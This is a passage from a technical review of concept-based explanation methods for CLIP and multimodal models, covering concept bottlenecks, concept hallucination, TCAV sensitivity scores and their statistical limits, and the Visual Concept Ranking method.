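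*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) introduces LaBo, which also automates the choice of concepts. The language model GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second language model splits them into short phrases, and a selection step keeps about 50 phrases per class. Only the weights need training. LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy across 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's image embeddings directly. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% and the linear classifier 51.7%.

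The selection step matters because a phrase that matches a class well may do little to help recognise it. "Four legs", for example, may score highly for both zebras and horses. The most similar phrases may also repeat one another. With one training image per class, keeping the phrases most similar to the class's photographs gave an accuracy of 54.6%, while keeping random phrases gave 59.2%. LaBo's own rule, which favours phrases that match only a few classes and together cover many of the candidates, gave 63.0%. With all the training data, the choice of phrases changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

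Yang and colleagues also asked people to look at the ten photographs that CLIP ranked highest for a phrase and pick those that the phrase described. On average, people picked only 14% of them. Low-resolution images in some datasets partly explain the low figure, but it also suggests that CLIP often responds to something other than the phrase's meaning. The figure was 22.5% for randomly selected phrases. LaBo's rule tends to choose more specific phrases, which CLIP matches to the right images less reliably.

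### Rebuilding an embedding from a few words

Scoring each name separately produces lists full of near-synonyms. SpLiCE, by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead looks for a few words whose embeddings add up to the image embedding. It minimises

$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_c w_c \quad \text{with } w \ge 0$$

where $z$ is the image embedding, the columns of $C$ are the text embeddings, and $w$ holds one weight per word. This is almost the same objective that CoX-LMM uses to score a new photograph. However, as Rocchi and colleagues point out, SpLiCE does not learn its dictionary. The vocabulary consists of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions from the internet. Bhalla and colleagues first centre the image and text embeddings by subtracting their means, then scale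 all the vectors to length 1.

To see how this changes the ranking, suppose that each embedding has three numbers and that a photograph of a zebra in grass is embedded as $z = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The table shows the scores for a vocabulary of three words, with $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Word | Embedding | Similarity score | SpLiCE weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| horse | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0 |
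| grass | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.4 |

"Horse" ranks second by similarity because its embedding is close to that of "zebra", but SpLiCE gives it no weight. Subtracting the weighted "zebra" and "grass" embeddings from the image embedding leaves $(0.2, 0.2, 0)$. The dot product of this remainder with the "horse" embedding is 0.16, which is less than $\lambda$, so adding "horse" would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error.

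As in CoX-LMM, each weight also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If we add the phrase "grazing zebra" and its embedding equals $z$, it gets a weight of 0.8 and the weights of "zebra" and "grass" drop to zero. Bhalla and colleagues found that most words in SpLiCE's explanations were nouns. They suggest that a noun can make adjectives unnecessary, as "lemon" does for "yellow" and "fruit". Similarly, "stripes" could get a weight of zero because "zebra" is in the dictionary, even if the embedding clearly encodes stripes.

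With 20 to 35 words per photograph, the rebuilt embeddings classified images nearly as well as the originals on two datasets (96% for both on STL10, and 66% against 67% on SUN397). They did worse on two others (86% against 90% on Caltech101, and 83% against 92% on VOC2007). Yet the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP that has no meaning in words. Adding class names such as "red-breasted merganser" to the vocabulary significantly raised accuracy on ImageNet, so gaps in the vocabulary also limit classification.

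SpLiCE is useful for summarising a dataset. In the "woman" class of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. Bhalla and colleagues then checked the images and found that at least 70 out of 600 showed women who were partially undressed or wearing bikinis or underwear. But SpLiCE can also list concepts that don't appear in the images. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for photographs of kimonos, although all of them showed real people.

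In a user study with 20 images, people rated SpLiCE's explanations as more relevant to the image than those of two other methods. These ratings don't show that CLIP's predictions depended on the words in those explanations.

### A high score can make a small contribution

In a bottleneck model, a concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight, $w_{y,c}\, s_c(x)$, so ranking concepts by score can mislead, as it can in CoX-LMM. If a photograph scores 0.30 for "grass" and 0.20 for "stripes", and their weights for "zebra" are 0.1 and 2.0, then "stripes" contributes 0.40 and "grass" only 0.03, even though "grass" has the higher score.

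Even this ranking depends on what we compare the photograph with. Suppose an average photograph scores 0.10 for "grass" and 0.195 for "stripes". Relative to that average, "grass" adds $0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.02$ and "stripes" adds $2.0 \times 0.005 = 0.01$, so the order reverses again. An average photograph would also receive 0.39 of the 0.40 from "stripes", and we could move that amount into the constant $b_y$ without changing any prediction. Contributions computed from standardised scores are therefore better for finding out what distinguishes this photograph from others.

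CLIP has no such weights when it classifies a photograph by comparing it with class names. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) therefore converts both the image and the class name into concept scores and multiplies the two scores for each concept. The sum of these products approximates CLIP's similarity score. To test causal influence, the method subtracts the largest products from the sum and measures how far the class score drops. The drop equals the subtracted amount by definition, so the test can show that a few concepts account for most of the sum, but not that CLIP relies on them.

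Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the concepts with the largest contributions are present in the image. They used about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts, such as "white throat". Their bottleneck model used ResNet-18, an image classifier, instead of CLIP. It computed concept scores from ResNet-18's activations, using concept vectors from support vector machines. The table shows how often the top-ranked concept was present according to the labels.

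| Concepts ranked by | Correctly classified images | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Weight | 48.5% | 39.2% |
| Contribution | 55.4% | 49.3% |

Ranking concepts by score gives a list that looks much more accurate than ranking them by contribution, but it omits the weights that determine the prediction. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by contribution, the top concept was absent from nearly half of the correctly classified images. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the model's most important concept was "white throat".

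Some of these cases may not be real errors. Scores from a support vector machine can be negative, and a negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so the absence of a white throat would reasonably count in favour of the redstart. The benchmark does not separate such cases from real errors. An explanation that lists only "white throat" would still mislead a reader.

Aysel and colleagues also drew a heat map for each concept and checked whether the map's strongest region contained the centre of the relevant body part. For the concept with the largest contribution, the strongest twelfth of the image contained the centre 13% of the time, and the strongest half contained it 59% of the time. Randomly placed regions of the same sizes would contain it about 8% and 50% of the time.

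### Concepts that are not in the picture

CLIP can give an absent concept a high score because the concept usually goes with what the photograph shows. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination. They compared photographs of a class with a certain part visible, photographs of the same class without it, and photographs of a class that never has it. The photographs showed monuments (MonumAI), birds (CUB) and everyday objects (ImageNet). The table gives the average similarity scores, multiplied by 100. The failure rate is how often a group of photographs without the part scored higher on average than a group with it.

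| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The score depends strongly on the class but hardly at all on whether the part is visible. Guessing would give a failure rate of 50%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since photographs without the part were more often close-ups, which may have raised their scores.

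The proposed repair, CHILI, separates the evidence from the object itself from the evidence from its surroundings. CLIP's image embedding is approximately a sum of contributions from each attention head and each image patch, so the similarity score is too. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that move information between patches. CHILI gives each head a weight based on how well its contributions overlap with the concept's outline in annotated training images. It uses these weights to split the score:

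$$S = S_{\text{object}} + S_{\text{context}} + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ collects the remaining terms. Only $S_{\text{object}}$ then goes into the bottleneck model.

Kazmierczak and colleagues measured the improvement with the AUC, the probability that a photograph with the part scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on MonumAI, from 0.50 to 0.60 on ImageNet and from 0.49 to 0.53 on CUB. The scores are better, but still too poor to use for determining whether a part is visible in a given photograph. Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

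One reason the repair is only partial may be that CLIP's patches contain information from other parts of the image, as the misplaced latents in VISTA also suggest.

### Phrases without visual content

Language models also write phrases that no one could verify from a photograph. For a dataset of skin lesions, LaBo's candidate concepts included "others may require medical or surgical treatment". CLIP still scores such phrases, and these scores add noise to the classifier's input.

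Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, favour phrases whose scores vary between images. They measure this by the standard deviation over a set of unlabelled images $X$:

$$V(c) = \text{stdev}\,\{\, s_c(x) : x \in X \,\}$$

The phrase with the highest value described a dark mole with irregular borders, while the five with the lowest values were all non-visual. With one labelled image per class, adding this criterion raised LaBo's accuracy from 36.5% to 53.2%. The gain was only 0.5 points with two images per class and 0.2 points with the full dataset (from 80.8% to 81.0%). Results with only a few images per class are erratic, and the accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier rose from 44% to 59% with a second image and fell back to 45% with four. The criterion makes the explanations more sensible by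 removing meaningless phrases, but it does little for accuracy once there are enough data. It also can't detect hallucination, because a score for "wings" that is high for every bird and low for everything else varies a lot, whether or not the wings are visible.

When a phrase includes the class name, CLIP can match it to an image using the name alone. Zang and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by comparing them with descriptions such as "California gull, which has gray back and wings". Accuracy was 75.0% with appropriate descriptions and 70.1% when they paired the class names with random ones. It fell to 22.1% when they removed the names from the appropriate descriptions. For birds, the three figures were 63.5%, 62.1% and 5.3%. A high similarity to the full description is therefore poor evidence that CLIP has recognised the grey back.

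One proposed method draws concepts from a large collection of captioned images, removes the names of classes, and keeps the concepts for which CLIP's scores agree with a language model's answers about which objects have the property. People judged 86% of the resulting concepts to be visual, compared with 67% of LaBo's. On bird photographs that the model classified correctly, the highest-weighted concepts described the image 67% of the time, versus 24% with random concepts from a language model.

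### Accurate classes from wrong concepts

A bottleneck model's accuracy doesn't show that its concept scores are right. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) found that random vectors gave about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 as the concept vectors for an equal number of named concepts.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores $a_1 + 2a_2$ and $3a_1 + a_2$. If the scores are 8 and 9, solving the two equations gives $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 3$. The scores contain all the information in the activation, so a linear classifier can do as well with them as with the activation itself. The same holds for larger activations if there are at least as many random concept vectors as dimensions in which the activations vary.

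Schmalwasser and colleagues then used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, whose correct concepts they knew. A bottleneck model that learned its concepts from CLIP's similarity scores got 56% of the concepts right but 99% of the classes. When they replaced the trained final step with a rule based on the true definition of each class, such as "red striped square", class accuracy dropped to 54%, because the rule could not compensate for wrong concept scores.

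The damage depends on the kind of error as well as the number of errors. When they flipped 25% of the true labels at random, the model still learned to recognise concepts with 98% accuracy, because random errors cancel out. CLIP's errors are systematic. If a labeller reports "boat" whenever there is water, the model learns to detect water. For common linear models, incorrect labels do no harm if

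$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_c(x)\, f(x)] = 0$$

where $\delta_c(x)$ is the error in the label for concept $c$ and $f(x)$ is the activation. In other words, the errors must be unrelated to anything that the activation encodes.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found the same pattern on photographs of faces, so it is not limited to artificial shapes, on which CLIP may do worse than on ordinary photographs. None of the bottleneck models based on vision-language models had a concept AUC above 0.5, yet all had F1 scores above 95% for class predictions. On birds, one model that took its concept labels from an object detector instead of CLIP's similarity scores reached an AUC of 0.79.

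### Training on marked regions

If similarity scores don't depend on the right part of the image, one can train the model to use that part. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) score every image patch for a concept and use the average as the concept's score. They train the last block of CLIP's image encoder together with the concept scores and the classifier, using images where people have marked each concept's location. The training rewards high scores inside the marked region and low scores outside it. It also alters the marked region, partly by blurring it, and rewards the model if this lowers the concept's score more than the same change to another part of the object.

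Yan and colleagues tested on six datasets whether a model's strongest evidence for a concept lay in the right region of the image. Their model passed this test more often than the best of 12 other bottleneck models, by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points depending on the dataset. The lead was still 3.4 to 29.3 points when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and marked regions. This is a much larger improvement than CHILI's, although the test measures something close to what the model was trained to do. The method also loses the main advantages of similarity scores, since people have to mark regions and the encoder needs further training. Its explanations apply to the retrained classifier, not to the original CLIP.

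## Scoring concepts by how sensitive the output is to them

Unlike a presence score, a sensitivity score measures how the output would respond if the activation contained slightly more of the concept. Kim and colleagues defined it for an image classifier as the directional derivative along the concept vector:

$$S_{c,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v_c) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_c$$

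Here $f(x)$ is the activation of photograph $x$ at the chosen layer, and $v_c$ is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The rest of the network, $h_k$, turns the activation into a logit for class $k$, the class's raw score before conversion to a probability. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per photograph, and the same gradient can be used to score any number of concepts.

A photograph can have a high sensitivity score for a concept it doesn't show. If $h_k$ is linear, with weights $w$, the score is $w \cdot v_c$ for every photograph, striped or not. A positive score for "stripes" on a photograph of a brown horse means stripes would raise the logit for "zebra", not that the network detected stripes. Achtibat and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from a concept's actual contribution to the prediction.

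### From one photograph to a whole class

To describe a class, Kim and colleagues compute the fraction of its photographs with a positive sensitivity score. They call this the TCAV score, for "testing with concept activation vectors":

$$\text{TCAV}_{c,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{c,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of photographs of class $k$. The score for "stripes" and "zebra" is 1 if more stripes would raise the zebra logit for every zebra photograph. Reversing a vector flips the sign of every sensitivity score, so if one direction has a TCAV score of 0.7, the opposite direction has 0.3. Random directions therefore average 0.5.

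In two widely used classifiers, many results were expected, such as high scores for "red" with fire engines and "striped" with zebras. Others suggested biases, such as a high score for "female" with aprons.

To guard against meaningless concept vectors, Kim and colleagues typically train each vector 500 times, each time with new random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to see whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

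The published code differs slightly from this description. It compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random images instead of with a fixed 0.5, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) also describes the test as a comparison with random vectors.

### The tests of 2018

TCAV scores are hard to check because usually nobody knows which concepts a network relies on. For their 2018 conference paper, Kim and colleagues used the same kind of classifier as in their saliency-map study, trained on pictures with a printed word. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct one, and used accuracy on pictures without words as an approximate ground truth.

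"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests TCAV on networks trained on pictures with printed class names, some of them wrong. For each class, it makes one concept vector from the pictures and another from the printed words, with all other pixels shuffled. The networks classified cabs well without the words, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, accuracy without the words rose as the words in the training data became less reliable, and the picture concept's TCAV score rose too.

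This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers four networks and two classes, and a picture and a printed word are much easier to tell apart than stripes and grass.

In the saliency-map study, people did little better than chance, and whenever one of the two kinds of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The study shows that those maps were hard to read, but since the participants never saw TCAV scores, it doesn't show that people would have understood concept scores better.

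Kim and colleagues also studied a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for level 1. This was consistent with a known error, in which the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2.

### Significant but unimportant

The t-test checks whether the TCAV score consistently differs from 0.5, which doesn't require a large effect. Suppose the rest of the network is linear and $w \cdot v_c = 0.001$. Every photograph then has a sensitivity of 0.001, so the TCAV score is 1. Retraining the vector produces a similar direction, so the score is likely to be 1 again, and the test gives a highly significant result for a tiny effect. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, note that networks become more nearly linear closer to the output, which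 pushes scores in later layers towards 0 or 1.

Schrouff and colleagues found such a case in a small network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the answer, and the network classified every test image correctly. Its activations still encoded colour. The output was less sensitive to colour than to orientation, but the TCAV score for colour was significant in two of the three layers.

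Pfau and colleagues tested GoogLeNet with concepts that seemed irrelevant to the class, such as colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks. The t-test gave a significant result every time. GoogLeNet may use colour to recognise aprons, but a test that always gives a positive result can't establish whether it does.

They recommend a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains vectors on the shuffled labels, and counts how often these vectors get scores at least as extreme as the real vector's. For shark textures, this reduced the share of significant TCAV results from 100% to 60%. The share fell to 13% when they also replaced the gradient with a larger step along the vector, and to zero after a correction for multiple tests.

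### From class labels to words and answers

The sensitivity formula doesn't require a class label. Any number that a model computes from the activation can replace the logit, provided it has a gradient.

For CLIP, the output can be the similarity between a photograph and a text. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) used the cosine similarity between photographs of zebras and "a photo of a zebra". They computed concept vectors for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" from example images at two layers of CLIP's image encoder. A positive score means that adding the concept would increase the photograph's similarity to this text. It might increase the similarity to "a photo of a tiger" even more, in which case CLIP could become less likely to choose "zebra".

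Cosine similarity has another peculiarity, which *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) derives for text embeddings and which applies equally to image embeddings. Let $u$ be the image embedding, $\hat{u}$ the same vector scaled to length 1, and $t$ a text embedding of length 1. The derivative of the similarity along $v_c$ is

$$\frac{1}{\|u\|}\,\big(v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}\big) \cdot t$$

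The bracket contains only the part of the concept vector perpendicular to the embedding. For example, if $u = (1, 0)$, $v_c = (1, 0)$ and $t = (0.8, 0.6)$, the similarity is 0.8 but the derivative is 0, because adding more of the concept makes the embedding longer without turning it. So a concept can account for all of CLIP's final embedding and still have a sensitivity of zero there.

For a captioning model, the output can be the log-probability of one word at the position where the model predicts it. If $z_j$ is the logit of word $j$ and $p_j$ its probability, the derivative of word $w$'s log-probability along the concept vector is

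$$D \log p_w = D z_w - \sum_j p_j\, D z_j$$

where $D$ stands for the directional derivative. The concept therefore has to raise the word's logit by more than the average over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. Suppose the only possible words are "zebra", with probability 0.6, and "tiger", with probability 0.4, and that "stripes" raises their logits at rates of 1 and 3. The sensitivity of the zebra logit is 1, but that of its log-probability is $1 - (0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3) = -0.8$. "Stripes" would count as evidence for "zebra" by the first measure and against it by the second.

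The result also depends on which token stands for the concept. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) represents "bicycle" by a set of tokens that can include other capitalisations, inflections, synonyms, translations and the first pieces of longer expressions. If a concept such as "herd" shifts probability from "zebra" to "zebras", its sensitivity score for "zebra" is negative, even though the model is no less likely to mention the animal. Summing the probabilities of all suitable tokens before taking the logarithm avoids this.

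A word's position in the output affects its sensitivity score because the calculation keeps the preceding words fixed. After "a photo of a striped", the model may predict "zebra" mainly because of the word "striped". If the stripes in the photograph made the model write "striped", the sensitivity score for "zebra" leaves out this indirect effect.

Preceding words can also make the next word almost certain, which shrinks the sensitivity to every concept. With two possible words, the formula above becomes

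$$D \log p_{\text{zebra}} = (1 - p_{\text{zebra}})(D z_{\text{zebra}} - D z_{\text{tiger}})$$

In the example, the sensitivity was −0.8 at a probability of 0.6. With the same effects on the logits, it would be only −0.02 at a probability of 0.99. A low score at a confident prediction doesn't show that the concept is unimportant, since the concept may be part of why the model is confident.

Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018), in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, measured how sensitivity to the image as a whole varies with a word's position in the caption. They studied recurrent networks, an older type of captioner, and computed the gradient of each word's probability with respect to the image's feature vector. In nine-word captions, sensitivity peaked at the second word, where 77% of the words were nouns, and at the ninth, where 89% were. The peak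 at the ninth word was lower, despite the higher share of nouns. The networks were about ten times as sensitive to the previous word as to the image.

Tanti and colleagues conclude that the image matters less as the caption gets longer and the preceding words become more informative. When they swapped the image for a very different one in a second test, the predicted probabilities again changed most at the nouns. The numbers may differ for today's transformers. Sensitivity also doesn't measure caption quality, since *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports that the two were at best partly related.

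An answer can consist of several tokens. Janizek and colleagues use its length-normalised log-probability, the average over its $L$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(w_t \mid \text{image, question}, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the activation at the last token of the prompt. Without the division by $L$, longer answers would tend to have lower scores because they contain more tokens. But the division also affects the sensitivity. Suppose an answer has two tokens and the first practically determines the second. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.4 for the first token and 0 for the second gets a score of 0.2, whereas the same sensitivity on a one-token answer would give a score of 0.4. Comparing different concepts for one answer is therefore safer than comparing one concept across answers of different lengths.

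The log-probability of "malignant" can also rise because the model becomes more likely to give any diagnosis at all, including "benign". To find out whether a concept favours one answer over the other, one can measure how sensitive the difference between their log-probabilities is to that concept. For single-token answers, this difference equals the difference between their logits, because both log-probabilities have the same normalising term, which cancels.

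### Two ways to rank the same concepts

After computing a sensitivity score for every image, the analyst has to combine them. The TCAV score uses only their signs, although Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use their sizes. Janizek and colleagues take the mean and test whether it differs from zero. The two methods can lead to different conclusions, as this example with five images shows.

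| Concept | Sensitivity scores | TCAV score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 | 0.8 | 0.344 |
| B | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.46 |

Concept A ranks first by TCAV score because four of its five sensitivities are positive. Concept B ranks first by mean sensitivity, with a mean more than four times as high as A's. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity, however small, and two of A's four positive sensitivities are close to zero. If these changed from 0.02 and 0.01 to −0.02 and −0.01, A's TCAV score would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, while its mean would fall only from 0.344 to 0.332. Wenkmann and Garreau found that such borderline images can keep the TCAV score unstable even when the concept vector has become stable.

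A few images with very large sensitivities can dominate the mean. Means for different concepts are also hard to compare. According to Schrouff and colleagues, Kim and colleagues counted signs because directional derivatives have no natural scale. All concept vectors have length 1, but photographs may vary much more along one than along another. Suppose that adding grass to a picture typically moves the activation by 10 along the "grass" vector, while adding stripes moves it by 0.5 along the "stripes" vector. If the sensitivities are 0.2 for "grass" and 1 for "stripes", then "stripes" ranks first. But in a linear network, adding grass would raise the output by $10 \times 0.2 = 2$ and adding stripes by only $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Listing the individual scores, or at least both summaries, makes such disagreements visible.

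### The same gradient with a different vector

The choice of concept vector can change even the sign of a sensitivity score. In the earlier example with noise in both numbers, the difference of means pointed along $(1, 0)$ and the classifier direction for the same concept pointed along $(1, -1)$. If the gradient is $(1, 2)$, the first direction gives a score of $+1$. The second, scaled to unit length, is about $(0.71, -0.71)$ and gives $0.71 - 1.41 \approx -0.71$.

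Pahde and colleagues tested this with artificial pictures of birds. Each of the ten classes was defined by one body part, such as the wings or beak, and the other parts were random. A network could recognise a class only by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. With vectors computed as the difference of means, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested. With classifier-based vectors, it was that far only in ResNet-18, and the scores in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 understated how much the networks depended on the part.

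Under this measure, TCAV scores of 0 and 1 are equally good, although a score of 0 would mean that the defining part lowers the logit. But when Pahde and colleagues looked at individual pictures, they found that noise in a classifier-based vector could make the overall sensitivity to a bird's wings negative when it should have been positive.

### What a small step misses

A gradient can miss the effect of a larger change, so a concept can score zero even when it matters to the output. Let $s$ be the amount of "stripes" in an activation, and suppose that the output is $\min(s, 1)$, which stops rising once $s$ reaches 1. For a photograph with $s = 2$, the sensitivity is 0, but removing the stripes would lower the output from 1 to 0. If the output is instead $\max(0, s - 3)$, the sensitivity at $s = 2$ is again 0, but raising $s$ to 5 would raise the output from 0 to 2.

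Integrated gradients deal with the first problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as the activation for a black image, to the actual activation. Schrouff and colleagues apply this to concepts. With $a$ for the activation and $a'$ for the baseline, their integrated score is

$$\text{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v_c\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot v_c \; d\alpha$$

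The first factor is how far the activation is from the baseline along the concept vector, and the integral is the average sensitivity along the path between them. For the output $\min(s, 1)$, with a baseline of $s = 0$, the sensitivity is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is how much the output would fall without the stripes. Whenever the baseline differs from the activation only along the concept vector, the score equals the difference between the two outputs.

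In the network that classified bars, colour was no longer significant with this score. Schrouff and colleagues also averaged the scores instead of counting signs, which may explain part of the improvement. The result also depends on the baseline, and no baseline is right for every application. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) also combines TCAV with integrated gradients to make the scores less local.

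Pfau and colleagues replace the gradient with a step of fixed length along the concept vector and measure the change in the class's probability. They tested this on a classifier of lymph-node tissue that they had trained on images in which cancerous tissue had higher contrast. To get a ground truth for each image, they changed its contrast by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. At one layer, their score identified the more sensitive of two images 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the gradient-based score and about 50% for guessing. The gap was smaller at three other layers, where their score was right 83–91% of the time and the gradient-based score 68–70%.

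The length of the step explains only part of this gap. When Pfau and colleagues shortened the step from 10 to 0.1, their score still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly. The gradient-based score they compared it with used the cosine similarity between the gradient and the concept vector, which ignores the gradient's length and therefore much of the difference in sensitivity between images. The ordinary directional derivative keeps that information, so it might have done better than their comparison suggests.

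## Ranking thousands of concepts in a medical multimodal model

Janizek and colleagues' method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), computes sensitivity scores for about 20,000 common English words, plus lists of specialist terms. An analyst who scores only a handful of concepts can't discover a shortcut that nobody suspected. The researchers compare VCR to a genome-wide association study, in which geneticists test a huge number of gene variants for a link with a disease rather than starting from one suspected gene.

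### From a word list to a ranking

VCR uses both the multimodal model under study and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The analyst also needs a probe set of a few hundred unlabelled images and a prompt with a small set of possible answers, such as "benign" and "malignant".

OpenCLIP scores every image for every word by cosine similarity. For word $k$, this gives a list $y_k$ with one number per image. The multimodal model then processes the prompt with each image in turn, and the analyst records the activation at the last token of the prompt. These activations form the rows of a matrix $A$. Ridge regression looks for the vector that best predicts the similarity scores from the activations:

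$$w_k = \arg\min_w \; \|A w - y_k\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Scaling $w_k$ to length 1 gives the word's CAV, $v_k$. Without the penalty $\lambda$, many different vectors would fit the scores perfectly, because an activation has thousands of numbers and the probe set has only hundreds of images. LG-CAV, by Huang and colleagues, also learns vectors from CLIP's scores, but VCR needs no labelled examples of the concept.

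The word's score, $\psi_k$, is the sensitivity of the answer's length-normalised log-probability along $v_k$, averaged over the probe images. Janizek and colleagues repeat the whole procedure on bootstrap samples, drawn from the probe set with replacement, and use a t-test to check whether the word's mean score differs from zero. With so many words, some would pass an ordinary test by chance, so they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of words. For 20,000 words, the p-value must be below 0.0000025. A word that passes has a consistent score across resamples of one probe set, but its effect may be small and its name may be wrong.

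With 328 skin photographs, the procedure took 60 to 90 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Going from 500 words to 20,000 added only about 8 seconds, since most of the time goes into running the multimodal model. The regression is cheap because its solution is

$$w_k = R\,y_k, \qquad R = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

and the matrix $R$ is the same for every word.

This formula also tells us something about the ranking. The similarity scores are themselves a product, $y_k = \Phi t_k$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are OpenCLIP's image embeddings and $t_k$ is its embedding of the word. If $g$ is the average gradient over the probe set, then

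$$\psi_k = \frac{g \cdot w_k}{\|w_k\|} = \frac{q \cdot t_k}{\|w_k\|}, \qquad q = (R\Phi)^{\top} g$$

The vector $q$ is the same for every word. Apart from the division by $\|w_k\|$, VCR therefore converts the model's average gradient into one vector in CLIP's space and ranks all 20,000 words by how well they match it. Words with similar embeddings tend to get similar scores, so ten related words at the top of the list may count as only one finding. A word can also rank highly because the list has no better word for what the model responds to.

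A supplementary experiment illustrates how noisy such a list can be. Janizek and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter model distinguish photographs of fish from those of golf balls, and ranked 3,000 words. The top 25 words for golf balls included "putting", "dotted" and "logos", which fit the dimples and printing on the balls, but also "tights" and "pantera". The top 25 for fish included "carp", "freshwater" and "fishery", but only nine were plainly about fish or fishing. The others included "syndicate", "suriname" and "sphere", which would fit golf balls better.

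### Artificial images with a known answer

Janizek and colleagues checked VCR against a known answer by training models to rely on particular features. They drew simple pictures with eight pairs of features: red or green, square or circle, one object or many, horizontal or vertical, empty or filled, striped or solid, left or right, and top or bottom. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model, to complete the sentence "This image is" with "positive" or "negative". In the training pictures, the correlation between a feature and the word "positive" took one of five values from −1 to 1, and the other feature in the pair had the opposite correlation.

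They measured each feature's real effect on 200 new pictures in which every combination of the two features appeared equally often. The effect was the average probability of "positive" with the feature minus the average without it. Ten repeats with resampled training data gave 800 comparisons between a VCR score and a measured effect.

The overall correlation was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but neither pair about position had a significant positive correlation. An image's CLIP similarity to a word like "left" may be a poor indicator of where an object is, which would leave the regression with no useful signal. The 800 comparisons come from 400 fine-tuned models, each contributing two features with opposite training correlations, so they are not all independent. But the trend also appeared in a second model and when Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned a different layer.

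Two of the six successful pairs passed only after Janizek and colleagues changed the words. None of the expected names for "empty", "filled", "striped" and "solid" was significant, so they looked at the top-ranked words and used "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" instead. These are reasonable descriptions of the pictures, and an analyst would also start from the top of the list. But VCR passed the test with names chosen in advance for only four of the eight pairs. Someone who had tested only one of the expected words for stripes would have concluded that the model didn't use them.

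A much simpler method did slightly better on this test. It correlates CLIP's score for a word with the model's output across the probe images, without using the model's internals. Janizek and colleagues use it as a stand-in for MA-MONET, an earlier auditing method that looks for concepts that correlate with a model's outputs or errors. They expected the simpler method to do better because it doesn't have to learn a vector from a small number of images. But it works only if the features have similar correlations in the probe set and the training data.

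### Why correlation fails when the probe set differs

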